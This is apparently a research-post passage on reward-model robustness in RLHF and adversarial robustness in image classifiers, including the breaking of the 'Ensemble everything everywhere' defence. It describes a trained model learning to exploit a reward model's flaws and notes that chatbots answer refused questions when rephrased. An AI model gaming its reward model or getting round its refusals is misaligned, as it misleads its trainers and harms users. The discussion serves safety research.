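FAR.AI's researchers worry most about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings. That training amounts to a search for the reward model's mistakes, because if the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, the first model can learn to produce them. The researchers therefore favour alignment methods that still work when the helper models have flaws.

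A commenter replied that this kind of training doesn't need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives, not about every possible input. When the main model finds a flaw in the reward model, its bad answers appear among those that people rate next, and the new ratings correct the reward model. On this view, poor robustness only reduces sample efficiency, so people must supply more ratings, and the commenter believed that sample efficiency improves as models grow. The argument assumes that the bad answers don't fool the raters too.

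One of FAR.AI's researchers partly agreed but thought the number of ratings might become impractical. Suppose a reward model's flaws come from combinations of 20 features, each present or absent. About 20 corrections might be enough if the model generalises well, but people would need about a million if they had to correct every combination separately. The Go program that had to learn to beat each variant of the ring separately is closer to the second case. The commenter relied on a general impression that such training works well commercially and is getting more efficient. Neither side measured how the number of ratings a reward model needs changes as models grow, which would settle the disagreement.

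FAR.AI's researchers expect their proposals to have only small side effects on capability. But they concede that making a model more capable may be one of the easiest ways to make it more robust. They therefore want safety researchers to aim at closing the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, not just at improving worst-case performance.

By that standard, work on CIFAR-10 has partly succeeded. The gap between clean and robust accuracy fell from 41.5 points for the Mądry team's network to 20 points for the best RobustBench entry, even though both kinds of accuracy rose. However, the gap can't be the only target, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label has no gap.

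### Robust vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, a researcher who has worked on both attacks and defences, thinks safety researchers should put considerable effort into robust vision. People recognise objects without being able to state the rules they use, so developers train models on labelled examples instead. The model agrees with people on almost all ordinary pictures, but an attacker can find the rare pictures where it doesn't. Fort expects the same problem when developers try to teach AI systems human values. He argues that robust vision has to be solved on the way to alignment, because it is the easier problem and has clear tests.

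Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, drew a similar comparison in remarks that Willison (2024) quoted. Researchers studying adversarial examples had a very simple objective, to keep the original label, and still struggled to find defences that worked. Chatbots that refuse a harmful question often answer it when someone rephrases it.

Fort also proposed a defence with Lakshminarayanan in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). They gave a classifier each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts. They also took predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer label a dog as "car" tends to leave the earlier layers closer to "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one confidently wrong layer cannot decide the answer.

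In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it again, keeping changes to the image within the standard limit of 8 colour levels.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, no adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, with light adversarial training | 78% | 51% |
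| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, tailored attack | 11% | 14% |

The randomness and CrossMax had masked the gradients. The tailored attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, averaged the gradients over many random versions of each picture, and used the altered pictures against the real defence. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation that allowed changes ten times too large. The table gives the corrected results, from 100 test pictures. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained models, which were not public, so the 78% and 51% figures remain unchecked.

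Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model is robust if the changes that fool it look meaningful to people. Attacks on their classifier often produced recognisable features of the new class, but the classifier was still not very robust. Zhang's team thinks the multi-resolution method is useful for other purposes, such as generating images and studying what a model has learned.

Fort's comparison with alignment is an analogy that doesn't depend on any one method, so the failed defence doesn't refute it. But the failure removes his main evidence that a design inspired by human vision can make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Fort considers adversarial training unscalable because it corrects mistakes one at a time. Bartoldson's team estimated that reaching human-level robustness would take an enormous amount of computation, which gives him some support. But the best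 CIFAR results that have survived tailored attacks still come from adversarial training.
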